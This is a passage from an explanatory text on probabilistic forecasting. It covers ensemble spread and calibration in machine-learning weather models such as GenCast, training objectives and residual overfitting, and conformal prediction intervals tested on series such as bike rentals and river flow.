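Weather forecasters also make long forecasts by feeding short ones back into a model, but they carry dozens of paths forward at once. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network from Google DeepMind that represents the atmosphere by six surface variables and six more at each of 13 pressure levels, on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points, or about 87 million numbers in all. The network forecasts the next state, 12 hours ahead, from the two latest ones. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and 40 years of ERA5 contain about 58,000 states at six-hour intervals. A VAR with a single lag fitted to these data would have about 1,500 regressors for every observation. Neural networks need far fewer coefficients because they apply the same weights all over the globe, but they can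 still fit noise in their training data.

A joint distribution over 87 million quantities is too large to write down, so forecasters draw samples from it. Weather agencies traditionally run a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting states, because observations only partly reveal the current weather and small errors grow quickly. Each run is called a member of the ensemble, and the average of the members serves as the point forecast. The leading ensemble of this kind, ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has 50 members.

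Prediction intervals come from sorting the 50 ensemble members. If the ensemble is perfect, the outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps below, between and above them. The interval from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest member spans 41 of those gaps, so it covers about 80% of outcomes.

### Spread, skill and rank

Weather forecasters call the spread-error ratio the spread-skill ratio. The spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance over all dates and grid points, and the skill is the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Price and colleagues use the standard definition for $M$ members:

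$$\text{spread-skill ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\cdot\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}.$$

The square root corrects for the size of the ensemble. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member. If each member has variance $\sigma^2$ around the true mean, the average of $M$ members has variance $\sigma^2/M$, and the difference between that average and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$. Without the correction, a perfect ensemble would look overconfident. The correction is 1% for 50 members but almost 10% for five. The five-member pressure ensemble in the first section had a ratio of 0.65, which becomes about 0.71 if its spread follows this definition. Intervals built from the raw spread still miss as often, but part of the shortfall comes from having so few members.

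Forecasters can also record where each outcome ranks among the sorted members, from 1 to $M+1$, and count how often each rank occurs. This rank histogram is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram, and a U shape again means too little spread. With 50 members, each bar should contain about 2% of outcomes. If the errors are normal and the spread-skill ratio is 0.8, each end bar contains about 4.5%, so about 9% of outcomes fall outside the ensemble's range.

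Both measures need careful interpretation at short range because forecasters usually treat a single best estimate of the weather as the outcome, and that estimate has errors of its own. In the first day or two, an ensemble that accurately represents uncertainty about the starting state will therefore look too spread out, and one that ignores this uncertainty will look better than it should.

### Why squared error produces smooth forecasts

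Suppose the wind at some place in three days is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east. A forecast of zero has a squared error of 100 either way. A forecast of 10 metres per second from the west is right half the time and wrong by 20 otherwise, so its average squared error is 200. For any distribution, a random draw from the correct distribution has twice the mean squared error of the distribution's mean. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast the mean, even when, as in this example, the mean is a calm that will not occur.

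On a map, this looks like blurring. When a storm could take several paths, the best forecast by squared error is a weak, wide storm spread over all of them. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind network trained on squared error, produced maps about as smooth as the average of 50 GenCast members. It also forecast wind speeds that were much too low at long range, because it predicted the average wind vector, and opposing directions cancel. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *ArchesWeatherGen* that training such networks on several forecast steps in a row lowers their RMSE further but makes the maps even smoother.

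Squared error also gives too little weight to rare events. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, trained HRRRCast, a network that imitates the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model with a 3-km grid. More than 90% of their training samples contained only weak events, so plain squared error mostly rewarded accuracy in ordinary weather. Giving errors for intense rain and strong radar echoes up to three times the weight improved forecasts of heavy events without harming the others. In seven months of real-time checks, the HRRRCast ensemble mean located radar echoes better than HRRR at thresholds up to 40 dBZ, a level typical of strong storms, though a single member did slightly worse than HRRR at that level.

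A forecaster can turn a mean-predicting network into an ensemble by running it from many perturbed starting states. Each run approximates the average weather that follows its starting state, so the spread among the runs reflects only the uncertainty about that state. It leaves out the variance that arises because the same coarse state can develop in different ways. This variance is large because the network's grid points are up to 28 km apart. The models that treated a forecast covariate as known had the opposite problem of leaving out the uncertainty about their input.

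### GraphCast and GenCast

Price and colleagues tested this kind of ensemble in 2023. They ran GraphCast from 50 perturbed starting states and compared its 2019 forecasts with those of ENS and GenCast. Perturbations based on ERA5's estimate of its own errors gave too little spread, so the researchers added random noise, smooth over distances of about 1,200 km, and chose its size to give the best forecast scores. The ensemble was still substantially underdispersed for almost all variables and lead times.

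GenCast produces distributions directly. It is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. To forecast 12 hours ahead, it refines noise in 20 steps and adds the result to the current state. Repeating this 30 times gives a 15-day path, and starting from different noise gives a different ensemble member. Training still uses squared error, but the task is to remove noise from real weather states, so the network learns the whole distribution.

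For forecasts at least two to three days ahead, GenCast's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 and its rank histograms were mostly flat. At shorter lead times it had too much spread, as expected when the outcome used to check it is a single best estimate. ENS was also close to 1 for most variables, but had too little spread for some, including temperature near the ground. The RMSE of GenCast's ensemble mean was also as good as or better than that of ENS on 96% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

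GenCast and GraphCast differ in architecture as well as training, so this comparison alone cannot show that squared error caused the missing spread. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* version of the paper, replaced GraphCast with a fairer baseline, a network with GenCast's architecture that was trained to predict the mean 12 hours ahead and run from perturbed starting states. This baseline's ratio was again substantially below 1, and its rank histograms were U-shaped, which suggests that the training objective caused the missing spread, not the architecture.

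The perturbed baseline was nevertheless a good forecaster by the usual score. It matched or beat ENS on 82% of the 1,320 combinations, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,m'}|x_m-x_{m'}|.$$

Lower CRPS values are better. The score falls when members are closer to the outcome and when they differ more from each other. Like the interval score, the CRPS is proper, but moderate overconfidence raises it only slightly. The table shows the increase for large ensembles with normal errors and an unbiased mean.

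| Spread-skill ratio | Increase in CRPS over a calibrated ensemble | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 2.6% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 67% |

The CRPS is proportional to the size of the errors, so a network with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.7 can score slightly better than a calibrated model if its RMSE is 3% lower. Ranking models by CRPS can therefore obscure undercoverage almost as much as ranking them by RMSE.

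GenCast's ratio in the *Nature* version was typically slightly below 1, probably because the ensemble members all started from the same best estimate, whereas in the 2023 version they started from perturbed states. Price and colleagues had also tested the shared start in 2023. It hardly changed the CRPS or the RMSE but left the ensemble with somewhat too little spread.

### Learning the spread from training errors

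A model that produces distributions can still have too little spread if it learns them from the wrong errors. Many recent models use one network to predict the mean and a generative network, usually a diffusion model, to learn the distribution of the residuals. These are the differences between the actual weather and the predicted mean. They are smaller and simpler than the weather, so the generative network has less to learn. Each ensemble member is the predicted mean plus one randomly generated residual.

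Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, traced these models' insufficient spread to the residuals used in training. Because the mean network was fitted to the training data, its residuals there are smaller than its errors on new data. The generative network learns to reproduce these smaller residuals.

Their argument starts with the average squared size of the residuals, which they call the residual energy. Write $M_{\text{in}}$ for its value on the training data and $M_{\text{out}}$ for its value on new data. That $M_{\text{in}}$ is on average no larger than $M_{\text{out}}$ follows in three steps:

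1. The mean network minimises squared error on its training sample. No network of the same design does better on that sample, including one fitted to an independent sample of the same size.
2. For the network fitted to the independent sample, the original sample is new data.
3. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the two networks have the same average error on new data. The error of the original network on its own sample is therefore at most that error, on average.

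The argument assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which neural network training does not guarantee. It does not require a linear model, normal noise or any change in the weather between training and use.

To get from residuals to spread, let the generative network produce residuals with mean $\hat m(x)$ and variance $\hat V(x)$ for an input $x$, and let $m_{\text{out}}(x)$ and $V_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the mean and variance of the actual residuals on new data. Then

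$$\text{ratio}^2=\frac{\operatorname{E}[\hat V]}{\operatorname{E}\left[V_{\text{out}}+(m_{\text{out}}-\hat m)^2\right]}.$$

The numerator is the ensemble's variance, and the denominator is the squared error of its mean. Suppose the generative network learns the training residuals perfectly and they average zero for every input. The numerator is then $M_{\text{in}}$ and the denominator is $M_{\text{out}}$, so the ratio is

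$$\sqrt{M_{\text{in}}/M_{\text{out}}}.$$

In a least-squares regression, this is the in-sample optimism described earlier, and it gives the same ratio of 0.70 for the model with 24 predictors. The ratio does not always fall below 1. If the generative network also learns to correct a systematic error in the mean network, and that correction carries over to new data, the denominator shrinks and the spread may be sufficient.

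#### Wind maps from coarse data

Kim and colleagues measured the gap in downscaling, which estimates a detailed map from a coarse one for the same moment. Although this is not forecasting, the two-stage design is the same. The inputs were hourly ERA5 winds on a 25-km grid, at five levels of the lower stratosphere over a 500-km square in the northeastern United States. The targets were the corresponding HRRR maps on a 3-km grid.

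The residual energy was 0.55 on the samples used for fitting and 4.29 on held-out samples, so the formula gives a ratio of 0.36. CorrDiff, an established two-stage model, had a measured ratio of 0.32 on the test year, 2021. If its errors were normally distributed, fewer than half of the outcomes would fall inside CorrDiff's nominal 95% intervals.

Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the held-out samples came from later years than the training samples. The mean network's predictions had almost the same distribution in both periods, so the weather had probably not changed much. But Carpenter and colleagues note that the physical HRRR model went through several versions between 2016 and 2025. An update during the study would have changed the relationship between the coarse and detailed maps, which would also have enlarged the later residuals.

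The table compares CorrDiff with other models on 600 test maps, using 12 members each. ReMatch is the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose.

| Method | RMSE | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model without a mean network | 1.857 | 0.64 | 1.191 |
| CorrDiff | 1.834 | 0.32 | 1.286 |
| CorrDiff with an estimate of the mean network's error | 1.858 | 0.87 | 1.155 |
| Two-stage model, fine-tuned on a held-out year | 2.015 | 0.65 | 1.144 |
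| ReMatch, same mean network as CorrDiff | 1.810 | 0.63 | 1.157 |
| ReMatch, stronger mean network | 1.719 | 0.72 | 1.098 |

CorrDiff, which adds a mean network to plain diffusion, cut the RMSE by 1% but halved the spread-skill ratio and made the CRPS 8% worse. A forecaster who selected models by RMSE would have chosen CorrDiff. Plain diffusion's spread-skill ratio was itself only 0.64, so the residual gap is not the only source of missing spread here.

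ReMatch replaces the training residuals with ones that resemble errors on new data:

1. Fit the mean network on part of the data, here 2018 and 2019, and calculate its residuals on a calibration set it has not used, here 2020.
2. Match each training residual with up to three calibration residuals that have a similar shape and come from similar coarse maps. The matching uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost.
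3. Replace the training residual with a weighted average of its matches, and adjust the predicted mean so that the two still add up to the true map.
4. Train the diffusion model on these replaced residuals together with the calibration residuals.

The replacement raised the training residual energy from 0.55 to 2.19, about half of the 4.29 on held-out samples. The gain is probably limited because averaging several residuals smooths out some of their variation, and because the matching favours calibration residuals close to the small training ones. ReMatch doubled CorrDiff's ratio and slightly reduced its RMSE with the same mean network, even though that network had one year less of training data. ReMatch's ratio was still 0.63 to 0.72, so its intervals would undercover. The model with an estimate of the mean network's error came closest to a ratio of 1, but its RMSE was higher than CorrDiff's.

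A second experiment used simulated turbulence, where Kim and colleagues could distort the coarse inputs by a chosen amount. As the distortion grew, CorrDiff's error rose and its spread-skill ratio fell. ReMatch had a better ratio at every level of distortion and a lower RMSE at every level except zero. ReMatch's ratio dropped sharply when the calibration set was cut to one sample for every hundred training samples, because so few residuals cannot represent the full range of errors. ReMatch also treats each output variable separately, so it does not preserve the connections between errors in different variables.

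#### An overfitted mean in a global forecast

Couairon and colleagues had already found the same problem in global forecasts. Their model, ArchesWeatherGen, averages four networks that predict the mean one day ahead on a 1.5-degree grid. A generative network then learns the residuals. They explain that when the mean networks overfit, the training residuals are too small. On test data, the generative network produces about as much spread as on the training data, but the ensemble mean has a larger error, so the ratio of spread to error falls.

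Couairon and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the generative network on data from 2019, which the mean networks had not used. A longer fine-tuning period might improve the spread further, but it would leave less data for the mean networks and could make their forecasts worse. They left finding the best split to future work.

An earlier version of the model, without fine-tuning, had a ratio of 0.7 one day ahead, rising to 0.88 at ten days. With normal errors, its 95% intervals would have covered about 83% and 92% of outcomes. The final model was only slightly underdispersed, about as much as ENS, and its CRPS was about 4% better than the earlier version's. The improvement was largest for geopotential, the variable that the mean networks overfitted most, which describes the height of pressure surfaces. This supports the diagnosis, but the final model also used a newer type of generative network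 and larger random noise when sampling, so the improvement cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

Couairon and colleagues also tried mean networks trained on several consecutive steps. These networks forecast better at long range on their own, but using them as a base for the generative network made one-day forecasts slightly worse, and the difference vanished at longer range. In *Statistical Calibration of ArchesWeatherGen for Enhanced Sub-Seasonal and Longer Predictions*, Brunstein and Lessig (2026) change the generative step instead. They run the mean network for several steps before correcting it, and give the generative network the whole path as input. They report better calibration at longer range.

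### Training on a probabilistic score

A single network can learn the mean and the spread together if its training objective scores the whole distribution. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) trained a global model this way. The model receives random noise as an extra input and produces a different member for each draw. During training it made 16 members from each starting state, and the objective was based on their CRPS. If the objective had been the squared error of each member, the model would have done best by ignoring the noise and predicting the mean every time. The second term of the CRPS improves the score when members differ, so ignoring the noise is no longer the best strategy.

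Bonev and colleagues trained their model on data up to 2016 and tested 50-member ensembles on data from 2020. The ensembles were more accurate than ENS and almost identical in accuracy to GenCast. They were slightly overdispersed for the first 24 hours and then underdispersed. Over longer lead times, the rank histogram gradually flattened and the spread-skill ratio approached 1.

Training on the CRPS matches the spread to the errors on the training data, so an overfitted network would still be overconfident on new data. FourCastNet 3's results for 2020 suggest that its overfitting was small.

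The CRPS also scores each place and variable separately. Bonev and colleagues point out that shuffling the members independently at every grid point would leave the score unchanged but produce impossible weather. Each town's intervals could then be correct while the forecast of a region's total wind power had far too little spread, because the shuffled errors would largely cancel. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective that compares the forecast and observed weather at each spatial scale.

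### Correcting the spread from past errors

Forecasters can also leave the model alone and correct its output. Price and colleagues compared raw ensembles, and noted that such post-processing could improve both physical and machine learning forecasts. The standard method is nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, which Tilmann Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and two co-authors introduced in 2005 under the name ensemble model output statistics. It predicts the outcome $y$ from the ensemble mean $\bar x$ and the ensemble variance $S^2$:

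$$y \sim N\left(a+b\bar x,\; c+dS^2\right).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct bias in the mean. The coefficient $d$ rescales the ensemble's variance, and $c$ adds the same amount to every forecast to make up for variance the ensemble always lacks. Neither $c$ nor $d$ can be negative. The regression is nonhomogeneous because its error variance differs from one forecast to the next, while ordinary regression assumes a constant variance.

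The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts and outcomes. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, the score has a simple formula:

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z)-1\right)+2\phi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density.

The pressure forecasts from the first section, with an RMSE of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread of 2.13, illustrate the choice between $c$ and $d$. Suppose the mean needs no correction. Setting $c=0$ and $d=2.40$ gives the right variance on a typical day, and so does setting $c=6.35$ and $d=1$. The two settings differ on unusual days:

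| Ensemble spread that day (millibars) | Stated standard deviation with c = 0, d = 2.40 | Stated standard deviation with c = 6.35, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.13 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

If days with little spread have small errors, the fitted $d$ will be large. If spread is a poor predictor of error size, the fitted $c$ will be large and $d$ will be near zero, so every interval will have nearly the same width. Scaling the spread by a single multiplier amounts to assuming $c=0$ without checking.

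The past errors have to come from dates outside the network's training period. Errors on the training years are too small, so fitting the regression to them would make the variance too small and reproduce the residual gap. Recent dates are usually best, because both the weather model and the season change, but a short record makes the coefficients uncertain.

The method corrects one variable at one place at a time, so a forecaster who needs the joint distribution must then restore the dependence between the corrected forecasts. It also assumes normal errors, which suits temperature and pressure better than rainfall. Conformal methods avoid this assumption by taking interval widths directly from past errors.

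## Correcting intervals after the fact: bike rentals and other series

Capital Bikeshare, the bike-share system in Washington, D.C., rents out the most bikes in summer, which is also when daily rentals are hardest to predict. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) forecast the daily count up to 16 days ahead with three pretrained models, Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5, each using the latest 256 days. Over the whole test period, the models' 80% intervals covered between 78% and 82% of outcomes. But coverage measured over 100 forecasts at a time rose and fell with the seasons, and in some periods dropped below 60%.

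Retraining a large model to fix its intervals takes a lot of computation, and a forecaster may not be able to do it. Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and sets the interval widths from the model's errors on data it was not fitted to. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the idea in 1998, and it works with any forecasting model.

### Split conformal prediction

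The simplest version has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the fitting set only.
3. Forecast each outcome in the calibration set and record the absolute error.
4. Sort the $n$ errors and take the one with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the intended share of misses. Add this error to each new point forecast, and subtract it, to get the ends of the interval.

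With 39 calibration errors and a 90% target, the rank is 40 × 0.9 = 36, so the interval is the point forecast plus or minus the 36th smallest absolute error. If every ordering of these 39 errors and the new forecast's error is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 40. The outcome falls inside the interval when the new error is among the 36 smallest, which has a probability of 36/40, or exactly 90%. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or the model is wrong.

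That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 39 errors, actual coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is about 1 point. With fewer than nine errors, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the interval is infinite.

The procedure doesn't use the model's estimated standard deviation, so the intervals are unaffected if the model underestimates its errors. The bakery's multivariate model had an RMSE of 18 loaves but an estimated standard deviation of 12.6. A 90% interval built from that estimate is plus or minus 21 loaves and covers 75% of outcomes. Held-out errors would give about plus or minus 30 loaves, compared with 33 for the model that uses past sales alone. The multivariate model's intervals would then be 10% narrower, in line with its 10% smaller errors.

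Observations in the calibration set can't be used to fit the model. Model B, the regression with 24 predictors and 80 observations, had an RMSE of 0.928, compared with 1.013 for the two-predictor model A. Holding out 39 observations leaves 41 for fitting. By the same formula, model B's RMSE rises to 1.225 and model A's only to 1.026, so the 22 extra predictors now make the forecasts worse. Leave-one-out intervals avoid most of this loss.

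### When the order of the data matters

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the data would not change its probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but bike rentals are not. For example, if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the winter calibration data and 1.5 in the summer forecasts, the 90% interval covers 73% of summer outcomes.

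Conformal widening can help even when the guarantee does not apply. In *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, Parrella and Wu (2026) forecast the volatility of simulated daily returns over the next five days. Their most accurate model was a hybrid, a neural network that takes parameter estimates from simpler volatility models as inputs. Its 95% intervals came from simulating future returns. To widen them, they measured how far each past outcome had fallen outside its interval, as a fraction of the interval's width, and extended both ends by the 95% quantile of those fractions. The table shows averages over 500 simulated series of 250 days.

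| Method | RMSE (thousandths) | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 4.78 | 90.4% | 16.8 |
| Hybrid, normal errors | 3.79 | 88.4% | 10.7 |
| Hybrid, normal errors, widened | 3.79 | 92.2% | 12.3 |
| Hybrid, errors drawn from the past, widened | 3.79 | 93.0% | 12.8 |

The hybrid had a 21% lower RMSE than GARCH, but its intervals covered fewer outcomes. After both corrections, they covered more outcomes than GARCH's and were 24% narrower. Parrella and Wu explain that the coverage guarantee fails here because neighbouring past outcomes share days, which makes them correlated, and because the network was fitted to the same data that supplied the calibration errors. Refitting it at every past date would have taken much more computing time. Errors on fitting data tend to be too small, which may be why coverage stayed below 95%.

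### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for series that change over time. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, uses it instead of $\alpha$ to choose the ranked error, and updates it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size.

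With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.10 to 0.055, and a hit raises it to 0.105. With the same 39 errors, the interval after a miss uses the 38th smallest error instead of the 36th. A second miss in a row lowers the rate to 0.010, which requires the 40th smallest error. Only 39 exist, so the interval is infinite for the next three forecasts. These are guaranteed hits, and they raise the rate to 0.025, which makes the interval finite again. Nine hits offset one miss, which matches the 10% target.

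Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

$$\text{number of misses}-\alpha T=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The working rate cannot go far below 0, where the interval is infinite and always contains the outcome, or far above 1, where the interval is empty and always misses. In this example it stays between −0.05 and 1.05. However the data behave, the number of misses can therefore exceed 10% of the forecasts by at most 3, or fall short by at most 19, so the share of misses must approach 10% as the series gets longer.

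The guarantee applies only to average coverage. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, point out that a method could satisfy it by issuing infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones the other 10%. They therefore also try to keep each interval's probability of containing the outcome close to the target. In their method, a second model predicts the size of the next error from the forecasting network's features, and the adaptive rule only has to correct what this prediction gets wrong.

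Small steps make the intervals steadier but slower to adapt. Cho and Matteson used a step size of 0.005, as in the original work. With an 80% interval, each miss then lowers the working miss rate by 0.004, so the interval could miss 50 times in a row before becoming infinite.

### Forecasting the size of the error

Adaptive conformal inference counts a narrow miss and a huge one the same. Cho and Matteson use the size of the error in their own method, volatility-corrected prediction intervals:

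1. Summarise the quantiles the model states for each date as a single standard deviation.
2. Divide each of the last 256 forecast errors by the stated standard deviation for its date.
3. Fit a GARCH model to these scaled errors and forecast the next scale $s$.
4. Multiply the model's stated standard deviation by $s$, and set the ends of the interval from the estimated distribution of the remaining errors.

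If $s$ is 1.5, the model is currently understating its errors by a third. In the basic GARCH model, the forecast scale follows

$$s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2,$$

where $e_{t-1}$ is the latest scaled error. With $\omega=0.1$, $a=0.2$, $b=0.7$ and a current scale of 1, an error of 1.5 stated standard deviations widens the next interval by 12%, and an error of 4 doubles it. Both are misses for an 80% interval. The method chooses among three GARCH variants and two error distributions by their coverage on the last fifth of the window, and fits a separate model for each forecast distance.

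Quantile tracking is a conformal method that widens the interval by a fixed amount after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Cho and Matteson proved that after a sufficiently large jump in volatility, if the first error is typical of the new level, GARCH's next interval is closer to the correct width than quantile tracking's, but their proof covers only that interval.

The tests used four daily series. Local coverage error is the root mean square difference between 80% and the coverage in every run of 100 forecasts. Even perfect intervals with independent misses would have a local error of about 4 points. The table shows TimesFM forecasts one to four days ahead. SPCI is a conformal method that uses a random forest to predict the next error's distribution from recent errors. Widths are medians, relative to the model's own intervals.

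| Series and measure | Model's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | SPCI | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington bike rentals** | | | | | |
| Average coverage | 78.2% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Local coverage error (points) | 7.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Width | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| **Colorado River flow** | | | | | |
| Average coverage | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
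| Local coverage error (points) | 9.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 6.2 |
| Width | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| **New York electricity demand** | | | | | |
| Average coverage | 72.1% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Local coverage error (points) | 10.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Width | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| **Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena** | | | | | |
| Average coverage | 75.9% | 77.3% | 79.1% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
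| Local coverage error (points) | 8.9 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| Width | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

On the river series, four of the five methods covered 81% of outcomes on average, but their local errors ranged from 6 to 19 points. The conformal baselines had larger local errors than the uncorrected model on every series in the table. This may be because they build intervals from past absolute errors and ignore the model's own forecast of which days are uncertain. Changing the step sizes for adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking did not consistently bring either method close to the volatility-corrected intervals.

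The advantage shrinks at longer horizons because GARCH forecasts soon return to the average volatility. For bike rentals 9 to 16 days ahead, the corrected TimesFM intervals had a local error of 7.7 points, against 8.0 for the uncorrected ones, and were 18% wider. On the river series, with a 90% target, the corrected intervals covered 86% to 88% of outcomes, while adaptive conformal inference covered 89% to 91%. Comparing median widths also favors a method that widens its intervals sharply for a few volatile weeks, because the median does not reflect how wide those intervals get.

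### Coverage in particular conditions

Errors can also depend on conditions such as the weather or the time of day. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) give more weight to past errors made in conditions like those of the new forecast, then use the weighted errors to set the interval's ends. One version of their method, TRACK, uses signed errors, so the interval can extend further in one direction than the other. Another, TRACK-Abs, uses absolute errors.

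The bike rental experiment used random forests, refitted on the latest 100 hours, to forecast hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals. It tested the last 2,000 forecasts against a 90% coverage target. To check coverage by condition, it divided the range of each of two covariates in half, which gave four groups of forecasts.

| Method | All forecasts | Low, low | High, low | Low, high | High, high | Average width |
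|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.3% | 80.7% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 1.43 |
| Adaptive conformal | 89.9% | 80.1% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 1.42 |
| TRACK | 89.3% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 1.12 |
| TRACK-Abs | 89.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 1.26 |

Split conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target on average, but it missed a fifth of the outcomes in one group and almost none in the others. Matching past conditions made coverage more even and narrowed the intervals. On hourly output from a Texas wind farm, split conformal coverage fell to 79% in one of the four groups, while TRACK-Abs coverage stayed between 89% and 91% in all four, with intervals 12% narrower on average.

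He and Yang then built regions meant to contain the next several outcomes all at once. They divide the squared error at each step by the recent average squared error for forecasts that many steps ahead, so that the harder, later steps do not dominate, and average the results into one score. The region contains every path whose score is below the weighted 90% quantile of past scores. They also tested an alternative that splits the allowed 10% miss rate evenly across the steps. With ten steps, each gets a 99% interval, which gives at least 90% joint coverage if those intervals are correct but is too cautious when the errors at different steps are strongly related.

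For the next three hours of bike rentals, TRACK's joint regions covered 90.2% of paths overall and 89% to 92% in each group. The alternative covered 92.3% overall and 86% to 100% by group. On the wind data, the alternative covered 96.5% of three-hour paths and 97.8% of ten-hour paths, both well above the target. Its regions were also 20% and 15% larger than TRACK's, measured by the side of a cube of equal volume.

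Weighting by conditions works only where there are enough similar past cases. In a simulation with rare extreme values of the covariate, TRACK covered 79% and 84% of outcomes in the two outer groups. A few extreme errors also made some simulated joint regions enormous. The theory assumes that the series' statistical behaviour does not change over time. No method can guarantee exact coverage in every condition without some assumptions or uselessly wide regions.

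### Several variables at once

A joint region for several variables also needs a shape, because errors in related variables tend to occur together. Li, Koa and Huang (2026), in *SPACE*, take the shape from the forecasting model and the size from its past errors. The model draws many possible futures for a date, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ gives the shape of an ellipsoid around their median $\mu_t$. The score of an outcome $y_t$ is its distance from the centre, adjusted for that shape:

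$$e_t=\sqrt{(y_t-\mu_t)'\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\,(y_t-\mu_t)}.$$

Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.8 in the forecast. If both outcomes are one standard deviation above their predictions, the score is 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above its prediction and the other is a standard deviation below, the score is 3.16, because that combination is unlikely under the forecast.

The ellipsoid's size comes from a quantile of recent scores. SPACE starts with a short window of past scores and extends it backwards while the older scores statistically resemble the latest ones. It then applies adaptive conformal inference to the miss rate.

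Li and colleagues tested SPACE on forecasts from eight kinds of model for seven datasets, including energy, traffic, weather and exchange rates. They compared it with five other conformal methods at a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Average distance from 90% (points) | Share of cases within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 0.3 | 100% |
| MultiDimSPCI | 3.2 | 76% |
| CopulaCPTS | 5.7 | 59% |
| Local ellipsoid | 8.3 | 46% |
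| Gaussian copula | 13.0 | 59% |
| Empirical copula | 16.5 | 48% |

The adaptive step is designed to push average coverage towards the target, so coverage over short periods is a harder test. Over runs of 30 forecasts, SPACE's coverage differed from the 90% target by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. Even perfect intervals with independent misses would differ by about 4 points by chance. MultiDimSPCI, which takes the shape of its ellipsoids from past errors, was off by 11 points on electricity data, compared with 4 for SPACE. On one set of electrical transformer data, MultiDimSPCI was slightly closer to the target than SPACE.

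When MultiDimSPCI's coverage was within five points of the target, its regions were typically smaller than SPACE's. SPACE also depends on the model's simulated futures. If they are biased or too similar to each other, the ellipsoid has the wrong shape, and only a larger region can restore coverage. Gradual changes are also difficult, because no single date separates the old scores from the relevant ones.

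### AI weather forecasts

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) corrects temperature and rainfall forecasts from three global models: GenCast, another neural network called AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with learned components. The ensembles had between 25 and 56 members.

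Their rule adds a padding $c_t$ to both ends of the ensemble's interval. Because the outcome of a five-day forecast is known only five days later, each update affects forecasts issued after that:

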